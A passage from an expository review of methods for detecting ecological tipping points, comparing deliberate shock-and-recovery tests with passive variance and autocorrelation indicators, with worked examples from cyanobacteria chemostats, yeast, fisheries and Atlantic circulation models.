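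Experiments on other organisms help more in judging whether ageing of the cyanobacteria cultures explains the result. The yeast study described in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* used replicate populations, whose density fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer near the tipping point, consistent with the rise in autocorrelation among the cyanobacteria. In *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013), researchers followed two interacting populations at once. They estimated the point at which the two would stay in balance, and then the fraction of a deviation from that point that remains after each time step. A fraction of 1 would mean no recovery, and theory predicts that the fraction rises towards 1 as the tipping point approaches. They too reported that they had directly observed critical slowing down. Three laboratory systems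 with different biology therefore show the effect, and an explanation specific to ageing cyanobacteria cultures would not account for the other two.

As the light rose, the population may not have had time to settle at each level. If the light increases during a recovery, the fitted curve reflects both the population's return to its stable state and the movement of that state. Raising the light in steps, with a pause before each shock, reduces this problem. But the pauses must get longer as recovery slows, and near the tipping point they would be too long for any practical experiment. Van der Bolt and van Nes also show that if the light rises fast enough, the modelled population can collapse at a light level it would survive under a slower rise.

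Repeated dilutions can harm the population if it has not recovered from one before the next. In the model, half of the deviation remains after five days at a light level of 800, and three quarters remains at 1,000. If an experimenter holds the light at 1,000 and removes 10% of the biomass every five days, the first two dilutions leave the population above the edge of its basin, and the third takes it below. The population then collapses at a light level it would have survived without the dilutions.

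The same accumulation distorts the measurements before it kills any cyanobacteria. As in the harvesting model, recovery from a large deviation is slower than λ implies, so late recoveries would look slower than they should. The trend would still be in the right direction, but extrapolating from it would put the tipping point at too low a light level.

How far this applied to the real cultures depends on how large the dilutions were and how fast the cells recovered. The dilutions were about five days apart on average, which is short compared with the model's half-life of at least three and a half days. If the real cells grew much faster than the modelled ones, the dilutions were far enough apart. A third vessel, with rising light and no dilutions, would show whether the dilutions mattered. If they did not, it should collapse at about the same light level as the others.

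### Hysteresis, and cells that adapted

Hysteresis is better evidence of alternative stable states than slow recovery is. In *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015) found hysteresis in light-stressed cyanobacteria. When conditions improved, the population recovered late, along a different path from its decline. They say earlier work had unambiguously demonstrated hysteresis only inside cells and in metabolism, never in a whole population or ecosystem.

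In the chemostat model, the dense population collapses when the incoming light reaches 1,047. Turning the lamp back down to 1,000, or even to 500, does not bring it back, because the remaining cells are too few to shade one another. They can multiply only once the light falls below 365.

Faassen and colleagues also warn that such systems can change so slowly that their state is hard to see. In the model, net growth cannot exceed 0.09 per day, the maximum production rate minus the loss rate. A population reduced to a hundredth of its former biomass therefore needs at least 51 days to regain it, even in perfect light. At an incoming light of 300, a sparse population grows at only 0.03 per day and takes about three weeks to double, so someone who watched it for two weeks could easily conclude that the collapse was permanent. Conversely, a population already past its tipping point can look healthy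 for weeks. A hysteresis experiment that changes the light too quickly will produce a gap between the paths under rising and falling light in almost any slow system, whether or not it has alternative stable states, so the experimenter has to wait at each light level.

The most awkward result for forecasting was that the cells adapted physiologically to strong light during the experiment, departed from the path the theory had predicted, and avoided extinction.

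A small adaptation of this kind can move the tipping point a long way. If the cells raised their optimum light level from 150 to 200 and nothing else changed, the tipping point in the model would move from 1,047 to about 1,810. A forecast based on even perfect measurements of the unadapted cells would then be wrong by more than 700 units, because it would assume that how the cells respond to light stays the same as the stress rises, when living things often adapt to stress.

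Diluting the culture regularly would at least show an experimenter that something had changed. In the model, at an incoming light of 900, the population recovers at 0.10 per day before the adaptation and at 0.18 per day after it. The experimenter would see recovery speed up as the light grew brighter, and would know to discard the old forecast.

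## Choosing the shock and estimating the recovery rate

In a shock test, the experimenter lets the system settle, records its normal state, disturbs it, follows its return, fits a recovery rate λ, and repeats the test at a higher level of stress. Mistakes at any step can hide real slowing or create a false trend. Because the true recovery rates are known in the chemostat model of cyanobacteria, it shows how large some of these errors can be.

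### The baseline

The estimate of λ depends on the baseline, the level that the experimenter treats as normal. In the chemostat model, the undisturbed biomass is 21.4 grams per cubic metre at a light level of 600 and 21.8 at 800. Suppose an experimenter removes 10% of the biomass by dilution at each light level, then takes one reading immediately and another when half the loss has grown back. With the correct baselines, the recovery rate is 0.15 per day at 600 and 0.11 at 800. If the experimenter keeps using the baseline from 600, an error of only 2%, the test at 800 also gives 0.15 and the slowing goes undetected.

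Each stress level therefore needs its own baseline, measured over a period much longer than the relaxation time. Outside conditions must also stay constant, because fluctuations can move the baseline. In *Bringing theory to life*, Kaul (2021) simulated the cyanobacterium *Aphanizomenon flos-aquae* under a lamp whose brightness changed randomly every 28 minutes around an average of 600. When the standard deviation of the brightness was between 200 and 300, the surviving populations never reached the density they would hold under constant light. When it was 320 or more, every population died out.

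### What to disturb and what to measure

In a system with several variables, only some combinations of them recover more slowly near the tipping point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) states that autocorrelation can serve as a warning only if the measured variable strongly reflects the combination that is slowing down. A shock test has the same requirement, and the shock must also disturb that combination.

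Suppose a shock has two components, one that decays at 1 per day and one that decays at 0.1 per day, and 90% of the shock goes into the fast one. Readings from the first two days give a recovery rate of 0.8 per day, eight times the true λ. After ten days, nearly all of the remaining deviation comes from the slow component, but less than 4% of the original shock is left to measure.

*Forecasting Bifurcations from Large Perturbation Recoveries in Feedback Ecosystems* (D'Souza, Epureanu and Pascual, 2015) gives an example from a shallow-lake model that tracks plant cover and the rate at which light fades with depth. Near the stable state, the slow part of the recovery appears mostly in how quickly light fades. An ecologist could also track plant cover, but noise would distort the result more.

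### How large a shock

A shock that is too small disappears in the noise. Suppose each reading has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the experimenter estimates λ from two readings, one just after a shock of size y₀ and one a time T later. For small errors, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of λ, is

(σ/y₀) × √(1 + e^(2λT)) / (λT)

The relative error in λ is smallest, at 2.9σ/y₀, when the wait T between the two readings is about 1.1 relaxation times. Here σ is the error of each reading and y₀ is the initial deviation. The error grows if the wait is so short that the deviation has barely changed, or so long that little of it is left to measure. If the readings have an error of 1% of the biomass, a 10% shock gives an error of about 29% in λ, and a 2% shock gives an error larger than λ. In the chemostat model, λ falls by 23% between light levels of 600 and 800,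 so one pair of readings at each level could not reliably detect the change even with 10% shocks.

Averaging 16 independent readings at each end would cut the error to a quarter. But natural fluctuations can last for days, so readings taken minutes apart are not independent and averaging them helps less.

The edge of the basin of attraction sets the upper limit on the size of the shock. Under constant light at 600, Kaul finds a stable density of 21.35 and a collapse threshold of 6.98. Removing 10% leaves the population far above the threshold, but removing more than about 67% causes collapse, even though the light is well short of the tipping point. The parameter table in the thesis differs from its computer code, and only the code reproduces these densities, but the difference rescales both equally and so doesn't change the 67%. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) calls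 this kind of shift shock-induced tipping.

In the model, the largest survivable removal shrinks as the stress rises, falling to 36% at a light level of 900 and to 20% at 1,000. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different system. Between two experimental settings, the relaxation time roughly doubled, while the distance from the stable state to the edge state, which lies on the boundary of the basin, halved. A shock that moved the system half of that distance at the first setting would move it to the boundary at the second.

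Long before a shock becomes fatal, it is too large for an exponential fit. These are the recovery times in the chemostat model at a light level of 600:

| Biomass removed | Days to regain half the loss | Recovery rate inferred from that time, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 11.6 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 20 | 0.04 |
| More than 67% | Never | None |

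An experimenter who removed half the population at a stress level of 600 would infer a recovery rate of 0.06 per day, the same rate they would infer from a very small shock at 1,000. Comparing recovery from a large shock at one stress level with recovery from a small shock at another is therefore meaningless.

Some bias remains even if the shock is kept at 10% throughout, because the same shock takes up more of the basin as the basin shrinks. At 1,000, the population needs 19 days to regain half of a 10% loss, compared with 12 days after a very small shock. Between 600 and 1,000, the true recovery rate falls by two thirds, but the rate inferred from 10% shocks falls by about three quarters, so the tipping point looks closer than it is. Smaller shocks at high stress would reduce this bias but make the estimates noisier.

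### Which part of the return to fit

If the plot of log deviation against time bends instead of falling in a straight line, the shock may have been too large, the baseline may be wrong, or a fast component may still be decaying. You can't detect any of these problems from the fitted recovery rate alone, so it is worth looking at the plot.

Near the end of the recovery, when the deviation is about as small as the noise, some readings fall on the wrong side of the baseline, and their deviations have no logarithm. If the experimenter drops these readings, the rest are the ones that happened to lie farther from the baseline, so the recovery seems slower than it is and the estimate of λ is too low. Fitting an exponential curve directly to the densities avoids this problem. The fit can also estimate the baseline, but only if the readings continue until the population has nearly levelled off. Otherwise,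 a slow return to a high baseline looks much like a fast return to a lower one.

D'Souza and colleagues discard both ends of the recovery, because noise dominates near the stable state and fast components may still be present far from it. Their simulations indicate how much data a fit can need. For a model of grazed vegetation, they used 100 recoveries at each stress level, with 20 to 30 readings in each, and tested errors of 10% to 50%. When they used only one recovery per level, they took 500 to 800 readings from it and tested errors of no more than 10%. Their method fits the whole shape of the return, so an experimenter who wants only λ could manage with less data.

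### Spacing repeated shocks

As recovery slows, the next shock may come before the effect of the last one has faded. If the experimenter uses the density just before each shock as the baseline to avoid a separate measurement, the remaining deviation biases the estimated recovery rate.

Suppose the shocks are small, equal and five days apart. After a while, the population settles into a cycle in which it regains in five days exactly what each shock removes. It returns to its pre-shock density just as the next shock arrives, at every light level, so the measured time to full recovery is always five days. Half-lives measured from the same baseline are almost as misleading:

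| Light level | True half-life in days | Half-life measured from the pre-shock density |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 2.3 |

A threefold slowing appears as an increase of about a sixth. Using the undisturbed density as the baseline removes this bias for small shocks, but the effects of larger shocks still accumulate and make late recoveries look too slow.

The safest remedy is to wait. The leftover disturbance takes 2.3 relaxation times to fall to a tenth of the original shock. In the model, that is 13 days at a light level of 600 and 40 days at 1,000.

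*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) shows that repeated shocks can also move the collapse threshold. Its modelled fish stock holds 100 kilotonnes when undisturbed and collapses below 20. The stock's recovery rate, λ, is 4 per year, so a small deviation halves in about two months. If a fleet takes 12 kilotonnes every three months, λ alone implies a cycle between 81 and 93 kilotonnes. The stock actually cycles between about 73 and 85, because it recovers more slowly farther from the stable state.

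With these harvests continuing, the collapse threshold rises from 20 to 54 kilotonnes, because a stock below 54 cannot replace 12 kilotonnes in three months. An extra loss of 35 kilotonnes would then make the stock collapse, although the undisturbed stock could survive a loss of almost 80. Meyer and colleagues also compare two stocks that have the same λ and collapse threshold but grow at different rates between that threshold and equilibrium. The slower-growing stock withstands less harvesting, but the two could not be distinguished by testing them with small, isolated shocks.

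Making the shocks larger and proportionally less frequent changes the risk of collapse. Taking 40 kilotonnes every ten months removes the same 48 kilotonnes a year, but the stock collapses. In a simulation of pollutant-degrading microbes, *Spatiotemporal disturbance characteristics determine functional stability and collapse risk of simulated microbial ecosystems* found that shocks every 20 hours made degradation fail after about 380 hours. With shocks every 80 or 250 hours, degradation continued for the full 2,000 hours, although at 80 hours it ran well below its normal level.

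The effect of repeated shocks can be mistaken for an effect of slowly increasing stress. *Phytoplankton responses to repeated pulse perturbations imposed on a trend of increasing eutrophication* describes an experiment in mesocosms (outdoor-style test tanks) in which some tanks no longer recovered after the third pulse before the experiment ended. Recovery changed significantly with the sequence of pulses, but nutrient enrichment, the slowly increasing stress, had no significant effect. Without tanks that received the pulses but no added nutrients, an experimenter could easily have attributed the failed recoveries to the nutrients.

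A longer pause between shocks can make a system tip when a shorter one would not. In a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation with two variables, temperature and salinity, Meyer and colleagues found that pulses of fresh water left the circulation in its original basin of attraction when they came 0.1 time units apart but shifted it to the other when they came 1 unit apart. After a pulse, the system moves farther from its stable state before it returns, so a longer pause can let the next pulse arrive when the system is farther away. Meyer and colleagues note that this cannot happen in a model with only one variable. *Recovery-induced tipping in Stommel's kicked ocean box model* studies the same two-variable model as a case of tipping caused by the interplay of shocks and recovery.

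### Forecasting from several sizes of deviation

The slower recovery from large deviations makes an estimate of λ less accurate, but it also contains information about the rest of the growth curve. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018) used this information, without needing a model of the population, to forecast a bifurcation diagram, which is a plot of the stable and unstable states at each level of stress.

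As a population recovers from a large shock, it passes through many densities. At each density r, Ghadami and colleagues estimated a rate from the readings one day earlier and one day later:

(ln r₊ − ln r₋) / 2

They call this a recovery rate, but unlike λ, it is the population's proportional growth rate at that density, which is zero at both the stable state and the edge of the basin. For each density, they plotted the rate against stress and extended the line to zero to find the stress at which that density would become a stable or unstable state. Repeating this for many densities traces both branches of the diagram, which meet at the tipping point.

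The harvesting model from earlier shows why this can work. At a biomass of 5 grams per square metre, the population grows by 0.577 grams per square metre per day when the harvest rate is 2.0, and by 0.288 when it is 2.3. A straight line through these values reaches zero growth at a harvest rate of 2.60, almost exactly at the tipping point of 2.604. But to observe growth at that biomass, the experimenter must remove at least 32% of the population's biomass when the harvest rate is 2.0, far more than a test of λ requires.

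Ghadami and colleagues experimented on budding yeast growing on sucrose. The cells feed partly on sugars that their neighbours release, so a sparse population dies out. Every 23 hours, the researchers moved a small fraction of each population to fresh medium. The stress was the dilution factor, which measures how strongly they thinned the population. They ran seven replicates of each experiment, starting populations at random densities below the stable one and following them back to it.

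Recoveries at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300 gave a forecast tipping point of 1,582. In direct observations, the population survived at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and a model fitted to the data put the tipping point at about 1,505. The forecast is only 5% above the model's estimate, but it overstates the remaining distance from 1,300 by 38% (282 units compared with 205). This error is dangerous for anyone trying to prevent a collapse, because the population could reach the tipping point sooner than forecast.

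The team also forecast the tipping point from data collected beyond it, at dilution factors of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, where every population dies out. Populations declined most slowly around the density at which a stable state would appear if the dilution were reduced. Extrapolating from these declines put the tipping point at a dilution factor of 1,547.

Both forecasts lie within the observed range, but the range is wide. Any forecast that put the tipping point between 100 and 300 units from 1,300 would have fallen within it. The model's figure is a more precise standard, though Ghadami and colleagues warn that the model does not quite match the measured states either. The experiment shows that the method can find roughly the right region from two stress levels, in a laboratory population with many replicates.

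The method also forecasts how large a shock the population will survive. At a dilution factor of 1,400, it predicts a stable density of 57,500 cells per microlitre and a collapse threshold of 24,800, so the population should survive losing up to 57% of its cells. A test based only on λ cannot give this figure without further assumptions.

Ghadami and colleagues smoothed their noisy rates by fitting a parabola across densities, and they expect the forecast to be less accurate farther from the measured conditions. Drawing a straight line through two stress levels assumes that growth at a fixed density changes linearly with stress, which is exactly true in the harvesting model but not in the chemostat model. In the chemostat model, at a density of 18.5 grams per cubic metre, the line through light levels of 600 and 800 reaches zero at about 1,340, but the tipping point is at 1,047. The line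 through 800 and 900 reaches zero at about 1,070. A third stress level would reveal the curvature, but D'Souza and colleagues caution that fitting curvature terms requires additional recoveries, and Ghadami and colleagues add that these terms can amplify noise.

### Shocks to part of a landscape

Nobody can remove a tenth of the coral from an entire reef, and doing so might destroy it. Clearing one small area completely is more practical. Van de Leemput and colleagues tested this approach in simulations by extending the harvesting model to two landscapes, a continuous square 100 metres on each side and a set of 100 randomly connected patches.

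They removed all biomass from either 1% or 5% of the landscape. In the continuous landscape, the smaller clearing was 10 metres on each side and the larger one about 22 metres. In the patchy landscape, they cleared either one patch or that patch and its four neighbours. They recorded how long the centre of the cleared area took to return to within 0.1 grams per square metre of its earlier biomass. Because the return was often not exponential, they used one divided by this time as the recovery rate.

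Recovery slowed smoothly as the harvest rate rose, in both kinds of landscape. But van de Leemput and colleagues point out that this is not strictly critical slowing down, because the cleared area is in the basin of the overexploited state and would never recover if it were isolated. Biomass has to spread in from outside, and less of it does when the surrounding area is heavily harvested. *The Impact of Spatial and Temporal Dimensions of Disturbances on Ecosystem Stability* calls this rescue and contrasts it with isolated recovery. When rescue dominates, local processes have failed, whereas in isolated recovery the disturbed place regrows by itself.

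Dispersal, the rate at which biomass spreads, therefore affects the result as much as stress does. Van de Leemput and colleagues compared two dispersal rates, one five times the other. With slow dispersal, even the 1% clearing could trigger what they call an induced collapse, in which the whole continuous landscape collapses before the harvest rate reaches the tipping point. With fast dispersal, it took the 5% clearing to trigger one.

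In a large continuous landscape, the risk begins at the Maxwell point, where the healthy and overexploited states are equally stable. Beyond it, a large enough clearing can spread the overexploited state into healthy areas. In the harvesting model, the Maxwell point is at a harvest rate of about 2.35, well below the tipping point at 2.604. A smaller clearing can still recover beyond the Maxwell point, though it may grow before it shrinks. With slow dispersal, the 1% clearing recovered at a harvest rate of 2.55.

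In the patchy landscape, a cleared patch could also stay bare indefinitely while the rest of the landscape remained healthy. This happened when too little biomass arrived to restart growth and the patch's neighbours did not lose enough biomass to collapse. It was more common when dispersal was slow. Such a patch has no recovery rate, so van de Leemput and colleagues left these cases out of their averages and counted them separately. Failures became more frequent as the landscape approached the tipping point, so an ecologist who averaged only the patches that recovered would miss a sign of weakness.

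Real landscapes vary from place to place, so further simulations varied the growth rate by up to 20% either way and placed the clearings at random. Recovery still slowed clearly when averaged over 100 experiments, but single experiments varied widely. Correcting for the size of the clearing, or for the number of neighbours of a cleared patch, reduced the scatter. A field team would therefore need to make several clearings at each stress level and record their size and surroundings. It would also have to keep each clearing small enough that it does not spread.

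## Inferring slow recovery from natural fluctuations

To infer the recovery rate λ from natural fluctuations, an observer has to assume a model of the disturbances behind them, since nobody recorded their timing or size. The usual one is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the deviation from the stable state, and the first term is the return to that state at rate λ. The second term is white noise, a series of small, independent random pushes of strength σ.

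### Two formulas from one model

Let V be the variance of x. Over a short time dt, recovery shrinks every deviation by a fraction λdt, which lowers the variance by 2λV dt, while new pushes raise it by σ²dt. The variance settles where the two balance:

V = σ²/(2λ)

For the autocorrelation, take two readings an interval Δt apart. A fraction e^(−λΔt) of the first deviation is still there at the second reading, and the rest of the second deviation comes from newer pushes that have nothing to do with the first. The correlation between successive readings is therefore

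ρ = e^(−λΔt)

Suppose σ² is 1 and the observer takes one reading per unit of time. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5, the variance doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61. In theory, both rise before a tipping point, as autocorrelation did in the cyanobacteria cultures.

An observer can calculate the recovery rate from the autocorrelation, using λ = −ln(ρ)/Δt. The variance gives only the ratio of σ² to λ, so getting λ from it also requires knowing the strength of the noise.

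### False alarms and missed ones

Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, warn that these indicators are reliable only if the noise is white and its character stays the same. The same numbers show what happens otherwise:

| What changes | True λ | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | λ inferred from autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
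| Nothing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Recovery rate halves | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Noise variance σ² doubles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Noise becomes persistent and stronger | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Readings acquire an error with variance 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.41 |

Doubling the noise variance doubles the variance of the system without any loss of stability. A run of stormier years could raise the variance of a fish stock in this way. Autocorrelation doesn't change, so an observer who calculates both statistics has some protection against a false alarm.

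Persistent noise is harder to spot. Droughts and warm spells last, so today's push often resembles yesterday's. Physicists call such noise red. If the pushes themselves die away at a rate θ, Morr and Boers give the autocorrelation at interval Δt as

(λe^(−θΔt) − θe^(−λΔt)) / (λ − θ)

With λ = 1 and θ = 2, this comes to 0.60, almost the same as white noise gives when the recovery rate is halved. If the noise is also strong enough to bring the variance to 1, both indicators match that case.

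Swapping λ and θ leaves the formula unchanged, so a system that recovers quickly under slow-changing weather produces the same autocorrelation as one that recovers slowly under fast-changing weather. To separate these cases, Morr and Boers estimate both rates together, either from the autocorrelation at several intervals or from how the fluctuations divide into fast and slow ones. To tell which rate is which, they must assume that the noise fades faster than the system recovers, or use outside knowledge. When they applied their methods to climate-model simulations of the end of the African Humid Period, the period when the Sahara was green, they ruled out changing noise as the explanation and found a loss of stability.

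Measurement error, by contrast, makes the system look more stable than it is. Because the error is independent from one reading to the next, it adds to the variance but lowers the autocorrelation. Error with constant variance does little to distort a trend, but improving instruments can create a false one. If the error variance falls from 0.5 to zero while λ stays at 1, the measured autocorrelation doubles from 0.18 to 0.37.

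Changes in observational coverage may have produced apparent warning signals in the Atlantic, where researchers look for signs that the overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, is nearing collapse. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) reports that these signals, found in salinity records, arose as coverage improved.

### Where the noise enters

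The model above adds noise to the population itself, as when a storm kills some of the fish. But weather can also affect a process, such as growth, or the number of animals the habitat can support. Dakos tested whether it matters where the noise enters, using the same harvesting model that produced the numbers for the square-root law. He raised the harvest rate in steps, ran the model for 500 time steps at each level, and averaged the indicators over 200 simulations.

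Autocorrelation rose as the system approached the tipping point, whichever variable or parameter the noise acted on. Variance also rose when the noise acted on the biomass, the growth rate or the harvest rate. When the noise acted on the carrying capacity K, variance fell over much of the approach and rose only very close to the tipping point.

The reason is that the system's sensitivity to the noise can change along with its recovery rate. If f_K is the effect of a small change in K on the growth of the population, the variance becomes

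V = f_K² σ²/(2λ)

In the harvesting model, f_K = rN²/K², so fluctuations in the carrying capacity K have less effect on a population that heavy harvesting has made smaller. As the harvest rate rises from 1.0 to 2.3, the recovery rate λ falls from 0.78 to 0.33 per day, yet the variance drops by 29%. At a harvest rate of 2.55, λ is down to 0.14 per day and the variance is still 14% lower than at 1.0. Someone monitoring only the variance would think the population had become slightly safer.

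Dakos found a second reason that slowing recovery can go undetected. When the environment keeps moving the stable state, the population fluctuates because it tracks that state. A naturally slow population barely follows, and follows even less as recovery slows further, so variance may not rise at all. Autocorrelation still rises, but it starts so close to 1 that it has little room for a visible increase.

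Passive indicators can fail for reasons other than noise. They failed in one of Dakos's three desertification models because the model's vegetation organises itself into regular patterns.

### Trends, windows and gaps

Both formulas describe fluctuations around a fixed stable state, but real records also contain seasons and slow drifts, which inflate both variance and autocorrelation. Researchers subtract a smooth curve from the record to remove them. They then calculate variance and autocorrelation within a window, often half the length of the record, and slide the window forward one reading at a time to plot how each changes. Successive windows share nearly all their data, so the plotted curves look much smoother than the evidence warrants.

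Subtracting the smoothing curve can remove the signal along with the trend. As recovery slows, more of the fluctuation takes the form of long, slow swings, and a flexible enough curve will follow them. In a simulation where the true autocorrelation rose from 0.5 to 0.99 and the true variance also rose, Dakos found that estimated autocorrelation rose whether he subtracted a stiff curve or a very flexible one. Estimated variance rose with the stiff curve but fell with the very flexible one.

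Gaps and bad readings cause further trouble. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, examined a check that other researchers had relied on. The idea was to estimate λ twice, once from autocorrelation and once from variance, and to trust the result if the two agreed. For the second estimate, researchers predict each reading from the one before and take the variance of the prediction errors, s², as a measure of the noise. Written with λ positive, the estimate is

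λ = −½ ln(1 − s²/V)

This protects the variance-based estimate against a change in noise strength, because stronger noise raises s² and V together. But the predictions use the estimated autocorrelation, so the second estimate is largely the first in another form. Liu and colleagues proved that in any record without gaps, whatever produced it, the relation between the two depends mainly on how far the first reading lies from the mean, compared with the typical deviation. Agreement between the two estimates is therefore no evidence that the model of the disturbances is right.

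They then generated 10,000 artificial series of 1,000 readings each and deleted some of the readings at random. The two estimates agreed noticeably less as the share of missing readings rose from 1% to 20%. A missing reading removes two pairs of neighbouring readings from the autocorrelation but only one value from the variance, so the two estimates use different data. In another test, they removed 5% of the readings and replaced another 5% with outliers. The outliers, which act like large, isolated measurement errors, lowered the autocorrelation and made the system appear more resilient, but they hardly changed the variance-based estimate.

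Real records can have this much damage, and some have far more. In the satellite record of vegetation greenness that Liu and colleagues used, 66% of the readings were missing in evergreen broadleaf forests, because clouds block the view, compared with 1.6% in closed shrublands. The forests also had more extreme outliers. Artificial series with the same gaps and outliers, but identical dynamics for forest and shrubland, reproduced the difference in the indicators between the two. So autocorrelation could understate a tropical forest's loss of resilience, and the warning would come late. Liu and colleagues suggest checking the indicators against recovery rates measured after large disturbances, in effect using the direct method to calibrate the passive one.

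### How long the record must be

Even with white noise, exact readings and no gaps, chance alone moves the indicators about. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, give the variance of an autocorrelation estimated from n readings as approximately

(1 − ρ²)/n

With two separate windows of 50 readings, one from before λ halved and one from after, the standard errors of the two estimates are 0.13 and 0.11, and that of their difference is 0.17. The true difference, 0.61 − 0.37 = 0.24, is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the usual 5% significance test would miss the change nearly three times out of four. With 200 readings in each window, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, and the test would detect it roughly four times out of five.

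By the time its recovery rate has halved, a system has covered three quarters of the distance to a fold, so missing this signal means missing a fairly large change late in the approach. In their review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) conclude that many ecological monitoring programmes produce records too short or too coarse for reliable detection.

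The window also has to be short compared with the time left before the tipping point. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen modeled an Atlantic circulation that reaches its tipping point 110 years after the stress begins to rise. A 50-year window can detect the rise in variance only once the system has covered about 57% of the distance to the tipping point, which happens about 47 years before it tips. But each estimate describes the middle of its window, so the observer has to wait another 25 years for the rest of the data, which leaves about 22 years. Closer to the tipping point, random fluctuations are likely to tip the circulation before another window has filled.

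Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, found the same problem in the laboratory. They heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long tube of flowing air until loud, self-sustaining oscillations began. They got less warning of the oscillations when they raised the voltage faster.

Researchers disagree about whether variance or autocorrelation is the better indicator. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find variance more reliable because it needs a shorter window. The running example also slightly favors variance. With 50 readings per window, the doubling of the variance is about 1.6 standard errors, compared with 1.4 for the change in autocorrelation. Dakos prefers autocorrelation, and in the heated tube it rose well before the oscillations began, while variance rose almost at their onset.

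The disagreement is partly because variance and autocorrelation carry different risks. Variance has slightly less sampling error when the noise is constant, but any change in the noise can make it misleading. Autocorrelation is less dependable in systems with several variables. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* reports that the autocorrelation of one species in an interacting pair is generally a poor indicator, while its variance still grows without limit at the tipping point. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found something similar in models of electricity grids, where autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables, but the variance of the voltage at points of demand rose consistently with load. An observer who doesn't know the system well has good reason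 to calculate both and to be suspicious when only one rises.

### What a shock adds

How much watching is one shock worth? The linear model gives an exact answer. Chigansky and Kleptsyna (2024), in *Asymptotic analysis in problems with fractional processes*, review how precisely an observer can estimate λ from a continuous and exact record. The measure is Fisher information, and one divided by it is roughly the variance of the best estimate. Information about λ accumulates at the rate x²/σ², because the pull back to the stable state is strongest when the deviation is large, while the random pushes stay the same size. In an undisturbed system x² averages σ²/(2λ), so watching yields information at a rate of

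1/(2λ) per unit of time

After a time T, the relative standard error of λ is therefore √(2/(λT)). Reducing this error to 10% takes 200 relaxation times, which in the chemostat model is more than three years at a light level of 600 and nearly ten at 1,000. Reading the sensor more often doesn't shorten this, because the formula already assumes a continuous record. If the real cyanobacteria recovered as slowly as the modelled ones, their month-long record, despite its thousands of readings, covers only about five relaxation times.

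The rest of the comparison is an original calculation, not a result of Chigansky and Kleptsyna's. It assumes that recovery is linear, that the observer knows the baseline and measures the deviation exactly and continuously, and that the noise is white and of constant strength. A shock of size y₀ then adds y₀²e^(−2λt) to the average of x² at time t after the shock. Adding this up over the whole recovery and dividing by σ² gives the extra information:

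y₀²/(2λσ²)

Now measure the shock in standard deviations of the natural fluctuations, so that y₀² = k²σ²/(2λ). The extra information becomes k²/(4λ²). Dividing by the rate at which watching supplies information gives the equivalent watching time:

k²/(2λ), or k²/2 relaxation times

A shock of five standard deviations adds as much information about λ as 12.5 relaxation times of undisturbed observation, and 86% of that gain arrives within the first relaxation time. One such shock would provide more information about λ than the whole month of undisturbed cyanobacteria readings, again assuming the model's recovery rates. Repeating the shock every three relaxation times provides information about five times as fast as undisturbed observation.

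The gain depends on the square of k, so small shocks add little. Removing 10% of the biomass is a shock of five standard deviations if biomass normally fluctuates by 2%. If it fluctuates by 10%, the same removal adds only as much information as half a relaxation time of observation without a shock, and is hardly worth the trouble. Even a single shock of five standard deviations leaves an error of about 40% in λ, so it is not enough by itself. A shock adds a fixed amount of information, while observation adds more as the record gets longer, so in a long enough record the shock makes almost no difference.

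Some of the assumptions favour the shock. In a real population, a deviation of five standard deviations may be well outside the range where recovery is exponential, the same problem that biased estimates from large removals in the chemostat model. An error in the baseline would also make the shock estimate less accurate. But the assumption of constant white noise favours passive observation, probably by more, because a passive observer has to know what the noise is like and an experimenter mostly doesn't. The timing of the shock is unrelated to the weather, so over several repetitions the random disturbances cancel and the average deviation falls as e^(−λt), whether the noise is white or red, weak or strong. Noisier conditions make the estimate less precise but don't make a stable system look unstable.

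### Systems that nobody can disturb

This comparison does not matter for the Atlantic overturning circulation, where a deliberate shock is not an option. Direct, continuous monitoring of the circulation began only in 2004, but sea-surface temperature records, made first from ships and later with other instruments, go back much further. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for the circulation's strength. Variance and autocorrelation both left their normal range around 1970. By extrapolating the trend, they estimated that the circulation would collapse in about 2057, with a 95% confidence interval from 2034 to 2128. They calculated that interval by assuming that the circulation is approaching a fold and that the stress rises steadily. The interval does not account for gradual changes in the quality of the temperature record, the kind of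 problem that affected the salinity data.

The ancient climate records that Dakos analyzed only partly support the passive method. Autocorrelation rose before the shifts, but variance showed no consistent trend and fell in some records.

Past records are subject to selection bias. Researchers tend to study a record because it ends in a collapse, but some collapses happen by chance in systems that were not losing stability. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that a system leaving its basin by chance makes one long excursion from the stable state. If that excursion fills much of the last window, variance and autocorrelation both rise, so the record seems to contain a warning even though recovery never slowed.

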